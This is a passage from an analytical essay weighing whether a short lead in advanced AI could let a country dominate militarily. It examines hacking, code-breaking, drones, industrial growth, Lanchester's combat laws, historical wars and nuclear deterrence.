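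A week later the NCSC sounded more worried. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in the best models changes the risks for every organisation. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one described attackers who mostly used cheap open models against neglected systems. Its reassuring finding about good practice may not apply in a war against a government with the world's best AI.

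### Could hackers switch off a fleet?

Armed forces have two main defences against this kind of attack, which are to isolate their networks and to repair flaws quickly.

Many networks are less isolated than their owners think. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the defence contractor Booz Allen in a laboratory copy of an industrial site. Starting from a computer at the edge of the site's systems, AI took just over 16 minutes to reach the network that controlled the machinery. This was possible only because a path connected the two. With a complete air gap, a person or device would have to carry the attack across, as with Stuxnet.

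But a fleet can't fight well without any connections. Its ships and aircraft share radar pictures and receive orders by radio, and every receiver is a possible way in for an attacker. Commanders could cut these links if they suspected an attack. That would protect the ships but leave each one fighting with much less information, which might be enough for the attacker.

Repairs have sped up too. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Each repair may ruin an attack that someone was saving for a war. But a repair protects a navy only once the navy installs it, and the navy may want to test new software for months before trusting it in a missile launcher. An NCSC official argued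 in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that defenders in general can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare.

An attack that relies on a hidden flaw is also difficult to use as a threat. pimpale distinguishes between public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which can frighten an enemy without being used, and covert ones, which stop working once the enemy knows about them. If a government announced that it could switch off a rival's fleet, the rival would search for the flaw. The government also could not be sure that the attack would work without a full rehearsal on the real ships.

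Suppose it worked and disabled 90 per cent of a fleet of 300 warships for a week. The remaining 30 would face the attacker's 100, so the middle version of the claim would hold for that week. But the attacker would have to sink or capture the other 270 before their crews got them working again, which would take missiles, aircraft or ships.

Russia tried something similar on a small scale in February 2022, when its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before the invasion. Ukrainian forces used some of those modems, but they kept fighting with other radios and phone networks, and Starlink satellite terminals began to arrive within days. One successful attack may therefore not be enough, though a much better attacker might have disabled the alternatives too.

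### Reading the enemy's messages

Hackers usually get around encryption by exploiting mistakes in software, not by breaking the underlying mathematics. AI has begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected methods or explain how they had found the weaknesses, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

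A small update can correct a software mistake, but a method with weak mathematics has to be replaced. The American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, are already available as replacements. They rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

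Replacements can have weaknesses too. In July Anthropic published an attack that one of its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview against HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages. Finding the problem early helped defenders, since nobody yet relied on HAWK.

In a war, breaking an enemy's codes could be more useful than disabling its computers, because the attacker could read orders before they were carried out, as in the example of the two roads. An attacker who could forge signatures might also be able to send false orders or install fake software updates. It isn't publicly known whether the new weaknesses affect any military system.

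Even a superintelligence could not break some codes. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and never reused, cannot be decoded without the key. Someone has to deliver the keys by hand and guard them, so pads are impractical for most purposes. But a navy could still use them for its most important orders, and a superintelligence would then have to steal the keys or bribe someone who had them.

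### Large numbers of cheap weapons

Aschenbrenner expects billions of drones. A simple attack drone costs about $500 in Ukraine, so a billion would cost about $500 billion, roughly half of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. If each carried a kilogram of explosive, they would need a million tonnes. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024 while fighting for its survival, and a billion is about 500 times that number. Even a country with enough money could not quickly get the motors, batteries and explosives.

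AI could make each drone more effective. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, often because their radio links were jammed. A drone that can recognise its target doesn't need the link at the end of its flight. If AI raised the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, that would have the same effect as doubling production. AI could also let one soldier direct dozens of drones instead of flying one.

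An AI leader's advantage might be smaller with drones than in hacking. The best AI models run on racks of expensive chips, but a $500 drone can carry only a cheap chip, so it has to use a much simpler program. A rival with last year's AI could probably write a program nearly as good. The leader would gain more from using its best models to design the drones, run the factories and plan the attacks.

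Small drones also have short ranges, often 10 or 20 kilometres, so someone has to carry them close to their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 from lorries parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, and destroyed or damaged a number of bombers. The operation used no ships or other aircraft, but it took about a year and a half to prepare. A million drones would have needed tens of thousands of lorries. A country attacking across an ocean with that many drones would need cargo ships or large aircraft and a way to protect them, unless it built much bigger and more expensive drones.

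### Outproducing everyone else

Aschenbrenner also thinks robots could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than its rivals' within a decade.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more detailed case without assuming superintelligence or new technology. Today, a second factory is useless if nobody is available to work in it. If AI could do all human work and control robots, factories could make their own workers, and most of what they produced could go into building more factories. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

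Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow using official American tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore go into making aluminium and how much aluminium goes into making aircraft. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method to these figures to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. The estimate is that output could double about once a year, or in somewhat less than two years if construction time is included.

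In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss much faster growth. Both are researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that can reproduce themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. They consider a case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would set.

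Energy needs alone make a doubling time of one week look very hard to reach with present technology. In a comment on the essay *the industrial explosion*, one reader objected that solar-powered factories could not copy themselves as fast as it suggests. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to produce as much energy as went into making it. Even if all that energy went into making more panels, their number would double only about every eight months (ln 2 × 12 ≈ 8.3), and the rest of the factory needs energy too. Better panels or other power sources could shorten this, but to reach a week they would have to produce as much energy as went into making them about 36 times faster.

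Many economists expect growth far below these rates. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate in effect assumes AI will get no better than it was in 2023, though it already has. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a more durable argument in 2017, that growth is limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. If machines make steel almost free but people still spend most of their money on nurses and houses, total output grows slowly.

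That argument is about the value of everything an economy produces, though, and wars depend more on the quantity of physical goods such as steel. A country could multiply its output of missiles while its total output, measured in money, rose modestly. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Amdahl's law applies here too, with *p* at 95 per cent, but it is less of an obstacle than in testing because workers can move between jobs, whereas extra people can't shorten a two-year test to a month.

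*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it isn't justified. That still seems reasonable. AI has improved enormously since 2023, but there is still little evidence about robots building factories.

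The table shows how much a two-year lead over an otherwise identical rival would be worth at different growth rates.

| Assumption | Output doubles in | Leader's output relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 3% a year | 23 years | 1.06 times |
| Growth of 30% a year, one reading of Situational Awareness | 2.6 years | 1.7 times |
| Binder, with a doubling time of two years | 2 years | 2 times |
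| Binder, without construction delays | 1 year | 4 times |

Binder uses the last figure and writes that a two-year head start "means four times the production". But in Binder's own model, growth is much slower in the early years because the first robots and machine tools would be scarce. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. On that schedule, a leader with a two-year head start would generate only about 1.4 times as much as an otherwise identical rival four years after the leader began, and twice as much after six.

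The two countries may not start with equal industrial capacity, either. China makes nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods and the United States about 17 per cent. If manufacturing grew at the same pace as electricity, an America two years ahead would still produce less than China after four years and only slightly more after six. China would also have several years to respond.

### Is adoption the slow step?

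In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise an objection that applies to all four routes. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use the product widely. AI may make invention very fast, but use spreads only as quickly as people and organisations change how they work, and more slowly still where mistakes could kill someone.

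Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

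Armed forces have often been slow in this way. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades the air force, not the navy, controlled the aircraft on British carriers. By 1941 Britain had lost its lead to Japan and the United States, which had better naval aircraft and more experience of using carriers together in large groups.

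Binder replies that a delay of a few years is trivial when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that it would not prevent the explosion. He adds that AI able to do any job would spread more like a wave of skilled workers than like cars or railways, because an employer could simply give it instructions. This argument has some force, since a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign the factory.

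A delay of a few years in adopting AI matters a great deal when the lead is only one or two years. The leader would stay ahead if both countries took equally long to adopt the technology, but one would probably be faster. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might reach AGI later but build an industry around it sooner. A government that can override planning objections and order its factories to change might overtake a country with better AI.

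War shortens the delay in adopting new weapons. Ukrainian soldiers made cheap drones one of their main weapons within about two years of the invasion, far faster than a peacetime ministry would have. But a country that has to adopt AI weapons after the fighting starts must rely on its existing forces to survive until the new weapons are ready.

Hacking is the clearest exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Unlike defenders, attackers don't have to retrain a workforce, satisfy a safety regulator or worry much about breaking things, and the NCSC noticed the rise in AI-assisted attacks within about three months of its start. Slow adoption could therefore help an aggressor in this one field by leaving the victim's old software in place.

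### What each route needs besides computers

pimpale notes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological ones need a laboratory, while cyberweapons need only a computer. Of Aschenbrenner's four routes, only hacking, including code-breaking, needs nothing more, and even hackers may need an agent to get them into an isolated network.

Weapons research starts on computers and can be finished there if the product is software. Physical weapons also need test ranges and factories, and a better torpedo still needs a submarine to fire it. Autonomous weapons need factories from the start, plus ships, aircraft or lorries to carry the short-range ones near the enemy. Industrial growth needs the most, including mines, power stations and several years free from bombing. An existing navy and air force would be very useful for protecting these sites during those years.

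So a country that hoped to do without conventional forces would have to rely mainly on hacking. The other three routes would give it better or larger conventional forces, perhaps with very small crews.

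## What do wars show about technology against numbers?

Better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, but only if the advantage in quality is large enough. To estimate how large it must be, military analysts often start from equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, worked out independently during the First World War.

### Lanchester's laws

Suppose a fleet of *A* ships fights a fleet of *B* ships, and every ship can aim at any enemy ship. Each ship in the first fleet sinks enemy ships at a rate *a*, and each ship in the second does so at a rate *b*. Then

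second fleet's losses per hour = *aA*

first fleet's losses per hour = *bB*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant while both fleets shrink. If they fight to the end, the fleet that started with the higher value of effectiveness × number² wins, a result known as Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger fleet fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more ships. A fleet of 100 facing 300 therefore needs ships more than nine times as effective as the enemy's to win. If the ships were equally effective, the larger fleet would sink all 100 and lose about 17.

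Under the linear law, fighting strength is effectiveness × number, so the smaller fleet's ships would need to be only three times as effective. This law applies where extra numbers help in one way but not the other. In a sword fight in a narrow pass, soldiers at the back can't reach the enemy. Gunners who shell an area without seeing their targets will hit more troops if the area holds more. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to hand weapons and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that poor skill is much easier to make up for under the square law. An army half as effective as its enemy needs 41 per cent more soldiers to draw level under the square law, but twice as many under the linear law.

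Whichever law holds, 100 ships that fight 300 to the end must sink more than three ships for each one they lose in order to win. The laws differ only in how good the ships must be to achieve that ratio.

A smaller force can also make its task easier by fighting the enemy one part at a time. If the 100 ships met the 300 in groups of 100, one group at a time, they would need to be a little over three times as effective under the square law, instead of nine. Lanchester originally applied his model to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar, according to *Lanchester combat models*. An AI that always knew where the enemy's ships were could help an admiral fight this way more often, unless the enemy kept its fleet together.

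The laws fit some real battles much better than others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an analysis of Iwo Jima, the 1945 battle between American and Japanese troops, in which the square law accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the data. This is only limited support for the square law, because the linear law accounts for 90 per cent and a third version for 94. For Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943, researchers found that the basic laws fitted the daily casualties badly. *Lanchester combat models* suggests that this is because the equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, when nobody keeps careful records, whereas battles with good records tend to be a series of small engagements.

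Modern warships also fight differently, with a few large salvos of missiles instead of steady gunfire. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, published a model of such battles in 1995. In it, a fleet outnumbered three to one can match its enemy if each of its ships has three times an enemy ship's striking power, missile defences and ability to survive hits. But a fleet that finds the enemy first may win before the enemy fires at all, and AI might be good at finding the enemy. So the ninefold figure shows how much numbers can matter, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

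### The Gulf War and its numbers

Aschenbrenner's main example of technology beating numbers is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. According to Situational Awareness, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Yet the ground war took only 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

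The claim about troop numbers is probably wrong. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, notes that Iraq's army ranked sixth at best, and that many of its reserves never turned up. American commanders put Iraqi strength in and around Kuwait at 545,000, but a study for the US Air Force put it at no more than 336,000 when the bombing began. The coalition had 605,000 troops at the start and 795,000 at its peak. By the time of the ground attack, it may have outnumbered the Iraqis by nearly four to one. There may have been only 183,000 Iraqis facing about 700,000 coalition troops, according to a congressional report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (1992).

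Nobody knows how many Iraqis died. Mueller thinks it was probably no more than a few thousand, partly because American forces buried only 577 and very few of the 87,000 prisoners were wounded. Other estimates run to 100,000 or more. The figure of 292 coalition dead includes accidents, and American Heritage gives 147 Americans killed in action.

The war as a whole therefore doesn't show a smaller force winning through technology, but it was still very one-sided. Before it began, the US Third Army forecast up to 20,000 Americans killed or wounded in the first five days of fighting, according to *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle calculates that the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory.

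Mueller's explanation is that the Iraqis hardly fought. Aircraft dropped 29 million leaflets warning them not to sleep in their tanks, and many soldiers took the advice, then surrendered when coalition troops arrived. His explanation fits the conscripts at the border better than the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks, and perhaps 2,000, survived the bombing and had crews who fought back.

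### The battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February an American cavalry regiment, advancing in armoured vehicles through a sandstorm, ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. One unit with nine M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. The Iraqis had the larger force, were defending prepared positions, and counterattacked.

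The M1's thermal sights, which detect heat, let American crews see through the sand when the Iraqis couldn't, but the sights don't seem to fully explain the result. The US Marines attacked elsewhere with 1960s tanks that had no such sights, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Biddle also cites mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where American units with M1s almost always lose to a practised opponent whose vehicles stand in for Soviet-made T-72s like Iraq's.

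Biddle argues that the Iraqis made mistakes that let American technology work as well as it did on a test range. They hid their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which did not stop shells and could be seen from thousands of metres away in the flat desert. Their forward outposts gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, so many were probably in air-raid shelters when the Americans opened fire.

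The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had reconstructed the battle on a computer in great detail, so they could rerun it with one thing changed at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis dug in properly and warned | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dug in properly but not warned | 5 |
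| Iraqis warned but badly dug in | About 2 |
| Iraqis warned but badly dug in; no American thermal sights | 39 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes; no thermal sights | 16 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes; no thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes; American advance badly strung out | More than 25 |

In the simulation of the actual battle, the Americans destroyed 43 vehicles for each one they lost. At that rate, their technology could have overcome odds of far more than three to one. But with both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the same American tanks and crews lost about five vehicles for every three they destroyed.

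Biddle concludes that technology and skill multiply each other's effects, though the results don't follow an exact product. Without the thermal sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes and about 37 more when they made only one. In Biddle's view, better technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between armies of equal skill.

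These simulations cover only one afternoon in one desert. The corrected Iraqis also fought as well as American troops would have in every other respect, while the real Iraqis fought far worse. Other analysts disagreed with Biddle, who answered them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press argued that either American technology or American skill would have been enough on its own. Press's evidence for skill was a battle at the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without losses. Biddle replied that the Marines were mostly defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. Press also thought the M1's armour made it nearly invulnerable, but the Iraqis destroyed four M1s in the battle Press cited by hitting them from the side or behind.

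Biddle also replied that he was explaining why the coalition's losses were so low, not why it won. His argument is stronger than Press's on that narrower question. But a country that hoped to replace ships with AI would be happy to win with ordinary losses, so Press's question is closer to the one that matters here, and the simulations are less informative about it.

AI might supply both halves of Biddle's combination by improving a country's weapons and helping its commanders avoid mistakes. But ordinary AI could help a rival's commanders avoid mistakes too. A one-word radio message would have been enough to alert the Iraqis at 73 Easting, and a cheap system could watch the desert and raise the alarm without being superintelligent. However, the simulated Iraqis still collapsed when they corrected only one of their two mistakes. A superintelligence might therefore need to find only one weakness,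 and most armies have at least one.

### The Spanish conquests

The conquistadors, whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare to the owner of a superintelligence, were much more heavily outnumbered at the start. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and within two and a half years the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.

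Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, used these cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with technology that is better, but not overwhelmingly so, if it also has more relevant experience. The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, horses, ships and a few guns. They had also spent decades conquering islands in the Caribbean, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like them. Pizarro could also follow the example of Cortés, who had captured the Aztec ruler Moctezuma.

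Historians now give much more credit to disease and local allies. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes a war in which indigenous people did most of the fighting on both sides. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, first fought Cortés and then joined him. When the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them, the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed many of its people, including Moctezuma's successor. Cortés returned in 1521 with fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and, by most estimates, many tens of thousands of allies. Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and an epidemic may have killed the previous emperor.

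So the force that took Tenochtitlan was large. But Tlaxcala had opposed the Aztecs for generations without defeating them, and Spanish weapons and tactics were part of the reason it wanted an alliance. Cortés also had 13 small ships built to control the lake around the city, which no local army could have done. Technology seems to have made the Spaniards valuable partners to local allies, whose numbers achieved much of what technology couldn't. The Spaniards also ended up in charge of their allies, which supports Kokotajlo's point about experience and political skill.

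In Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured the ports of Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with small fleets, and with little more than a thousand men at Malacca. Disease can't explain these victories, because people around the Indian Ocean already had much the same diseases as Europeans. However, the Portuguese advantage in technology was naval, and they mainly took ports that their ships could reach and supply. They didn't conquer the large states inland.

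Peoples who had time to learn from the Europeans did better. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese workshops soon copied Portuguese cannon. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and kept most of their land from the Spanish Empire for more than two centuries. A rival with its own AI researchers could also learn, which makes it much more like Ming China than like the Incas.

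### Drones and counter-measures in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have learned quickly. The defence analyst Paul Scharre described war to the US Senate as a cycle of innovations, counter-measures and responses to them (Scharre (2015), in *Future of Warfare*). In Ukraine one turn of this cycle can take weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a satellite-guided artillery shell hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their jamming.

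Drones went through the same cycle several times. When soldiers jammed the radio links of small attack drones, engineers on the other side changed the frequencies. In 2024 Russian units began to use large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, and Ukraine soon had them too. Troops then hung nets over roads to catch the drones. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves for the last few hundred metres if they lose their link, and some long-range ones navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground.

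Individual devices lost their advantage quickly, but drones in general did not. They now cause most Russian casualties and make it hard for either army to gather troops for an attack. Because both armies have them in huge numbers, neither has won the war with them.

This could support the case for AI dominance. If a rival needs six weeks to develop a countermeasure and an AI can produce a new weapon every week, the leader will always have weapons that the rival can't yet stop. The leader might therefore stay ahead by adapting faster, even though no single invention gives it a lasting advantage. This is more plausible for software than for anything that has to be manufactured.

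Ukraine's greatest success against a larger force was at sea. It had almost no warships, but by early 2024 its missiles and explosive drone boats had sunk 13 Russian ships and damaged dozens more. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. Russia moved much of its Black Sea Fleet to ports farther away, and Ukraine could export grain by sea again. So the number of warships can matter much less than it used to, at least near a hostile coast. But Ukraine's AI wasn't much better than Russia's. Ukraine used cheap weapons well, which a country without AI dominance could also do.

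### The 2026 war with Iran

Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that drones and AI are reducing the strongest military's lead because weaker countries can get them too. His main example is the American war with Iran, which lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026.

Although the United States controlled the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes, Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 early-warning aircraft, whose loss left the United States with only 15. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government was still in power and still had a stranglehold on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

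Iran had prepared for this kind of war for decades. It wanted an arms industry that didn't depend on foreign powers or expensive equipment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and it flew its first drone in 1985. In the first week of Iran's retaliation, drones accounted for about 71 per cent of recorded strikes on the Gulf states (Zakaria, *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*). *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) calls this "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. For most of the past 50 years, armed forces usually had to choose between accuracy and numbers.

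Much of Scharre's argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. Iran's Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or as little as $7,000 by some recent estimates. The table uses the prices he gives and assumes that one interceptor stops each drone.

| Interceptor | Price | Cost per dollar of a $35,000 drone | Cost per dollar of a $7,000 drone |
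|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.57 | $17.86 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.14 |

The Patriot figures are the worst case, since defenders can use cheaper weapons against many drones. They also leave out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Spending $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft is a bargain. The shortage of missiles is more serious than their price, because the United States used about half its Patriots in the war and 50 to 80 per cent of its interceptors for another system, THAAD, and replacing them will take years.

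American forces also used AI in this war to combine intelligence from many sources and to help rank targets and plan groups of strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Commanders often redirected aircraft to new targets mid-flight. Scharre thinks this war probably included the first significant battlefield use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

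There is no good public estimate of how much difference AI made. The number of strikes isn't enough to work it out, because nobody knows how many there would have been without AI, or how many hit something that mattered. Scharre himself urges the Pentagon to start measuring whether AI makes its work faster and more accurate. The war does show that the country with the world's leading AI companies and a much stronger air force couldn't stop a weaker enemy from hitting back.

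That is evidence against the view that today's lead is enough, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Scharre describes American and Chinese AI as close to parity, with the best Chinese models only a few months behind, so his argument is about a world where nobody has AI dominance. The United States was also using AI mostly to plan attacks with weapons it already had. The war might have been very different with a system that could design a $5,000 interceptor or find every hidden launcher in Iran.

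Older kinds of superiority still had value in the war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* presents the war as both a showcase for American long-range precision weapons and a warning about weaknesses. Seven American deaths is very few for a war on this scale, and Iran couldn't protect its own territory even though it could punish its enemies.

### Winning battles and getting one's way

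After the 1991 Gulf War, many Americans came to expect technology and air power to achieve political goals as well as military ones. The air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened this belief, although Malkasian points out in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that local ground forces were also fighting there. The much longer wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then tested the belief.

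In Afghanistan, American aircraft and Afghan allies on the ground drove the Taliban from power in about two months in late 2001. The United States stayed for 20 years and lost about 2,400 troops, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. The Afghan government's forces had about 300,000 members on paper, several times the usual estimates of Taliban strength, and they had aircraft when the Taliban had almost none. But by then neither numbers nor technology could make up for soldiers who wouldn't fight. Some of the 300,000 existed only on the payroll, others were unwilling to die for the government, and foreign contractors who maintained the aircraft were leaving.

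American forces captured Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but insurgents with homemade roadside bombs went on to kill many of the roughly 4,500 American troops who died in Iraq. The United States eventually adapted, sending about 10,000 better-armoured vehicles in a year and a half after its defence secretary made them a priority in 2007. But the war left Iran with more influence in Iraq than it had under Saddam Hussein, which Washington did not want.

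Much better AI might have helped to find bomb-makers in a crowd, or to translate every intercepted phone call. Situational Awareness imagines a dictator with millions of robotic police, mass surveillance and nearly perfect lie detection. An occupying power with the same tools wouldn't need many loyal locals, and could perhaps hold a country that hated it. That would remove one of the oldest limits on conquest, but it would take very large numbers of machines on the ground.

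A country that wanted only to stop an invasion fleet or reopen a shipping route could succeed without occupying territory or controlling anyone's politics. The gap between winning militarily and achieving a war's goals matters most for the strong version of the claim, because making a rival obey is a much larger goal than sinking its ships.

### How large a lead, and against whom?

The wars with the most one-sided battles were fought between sides with very large gaps in technology. Aschenbrenner puts the American lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years, and the Spaniards had steel and guns against people whose weapons were mostly stone, bronze and wood. Such gaps are unusual. Biddle, in a study cited by Scharre, found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992 the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart.

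A country with a short lead in AI would have to improve its weapons extremely fast to open a gap like the one in 1991. Suppose its military technology advances at ten times the normal pace for two years, while its rival's advances at the normal pace until the rival has equally good AI at the end of that time. The leader would make 20 years of progress and the rival two, a gap of 18 years. The table gives the gap for other cases. Its first two speeds come from the earlier example of a 15-year missile programme, in which AI did the thinking ten times faster. Testing and building took as long as before in the first case and a quarter as long in the second.

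| Speed of the leader's weapons progress | One-year AI lead | Two-year AI lead | Three-year AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times normal | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 6.25 times normal | 5 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 10 times normal | 9 years | 18 years | 27 years |

Only the last row comes close to Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War, and only for leads of two or three years. In the first row, a two-year lead in AI would give the leader no greater advantage in weapons than countries have often had in ordinary wars. The calculation also assumes that the leader can equip its forces with new weapons as fast as it invents them. In 1991 American troops had already had years to practise with their thermal sights and guided bombs.

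A smaller gap might be enough against an enemy that made serious mistakes than against one that made very few. Timing also matters. An advantage that lasts six weeks could decide a battle, or even a short war that the leading country started when it chose. It would be much less useful to a country that had to defend itself for years, as Ukraine has.

Iraq in 1991 also had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy most of its army in Kuwait without risking a nuclear strike on Washington or London. Against Russia or China, even a victory as complete as the Battle of 73 Easting wouldn't remove that risk.

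## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

Suppose a country with superintelligence sank all 300 of a rival's warships and then ordered the rival to disarm. The rival could refuse if it could still destroy the attacker's ten largest cities. The strong version of the claim, unlike the middle version, therefore depends on whether AI could remove that ability.

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that nuclear weapons would probably still protect a country whose AI was much worse than its rival's. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth, but they can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about. Winter-Levy said that between nuclear powers, the outcome depends less on who has more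 weapons or money than on who is willing to take the greater risk.

But nuclear deterrence protects only what a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. If deterrence survives AGI, they expect the country that has AGI to become much better at winning proxy wars. A United States without AGI could still defend itself, but it might have to accept Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That outcome would fit the middle version of the claim and contradict the strong one.

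### What an attacker would have to destroy

A country has second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. An attacker could try to remove that capability with a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.

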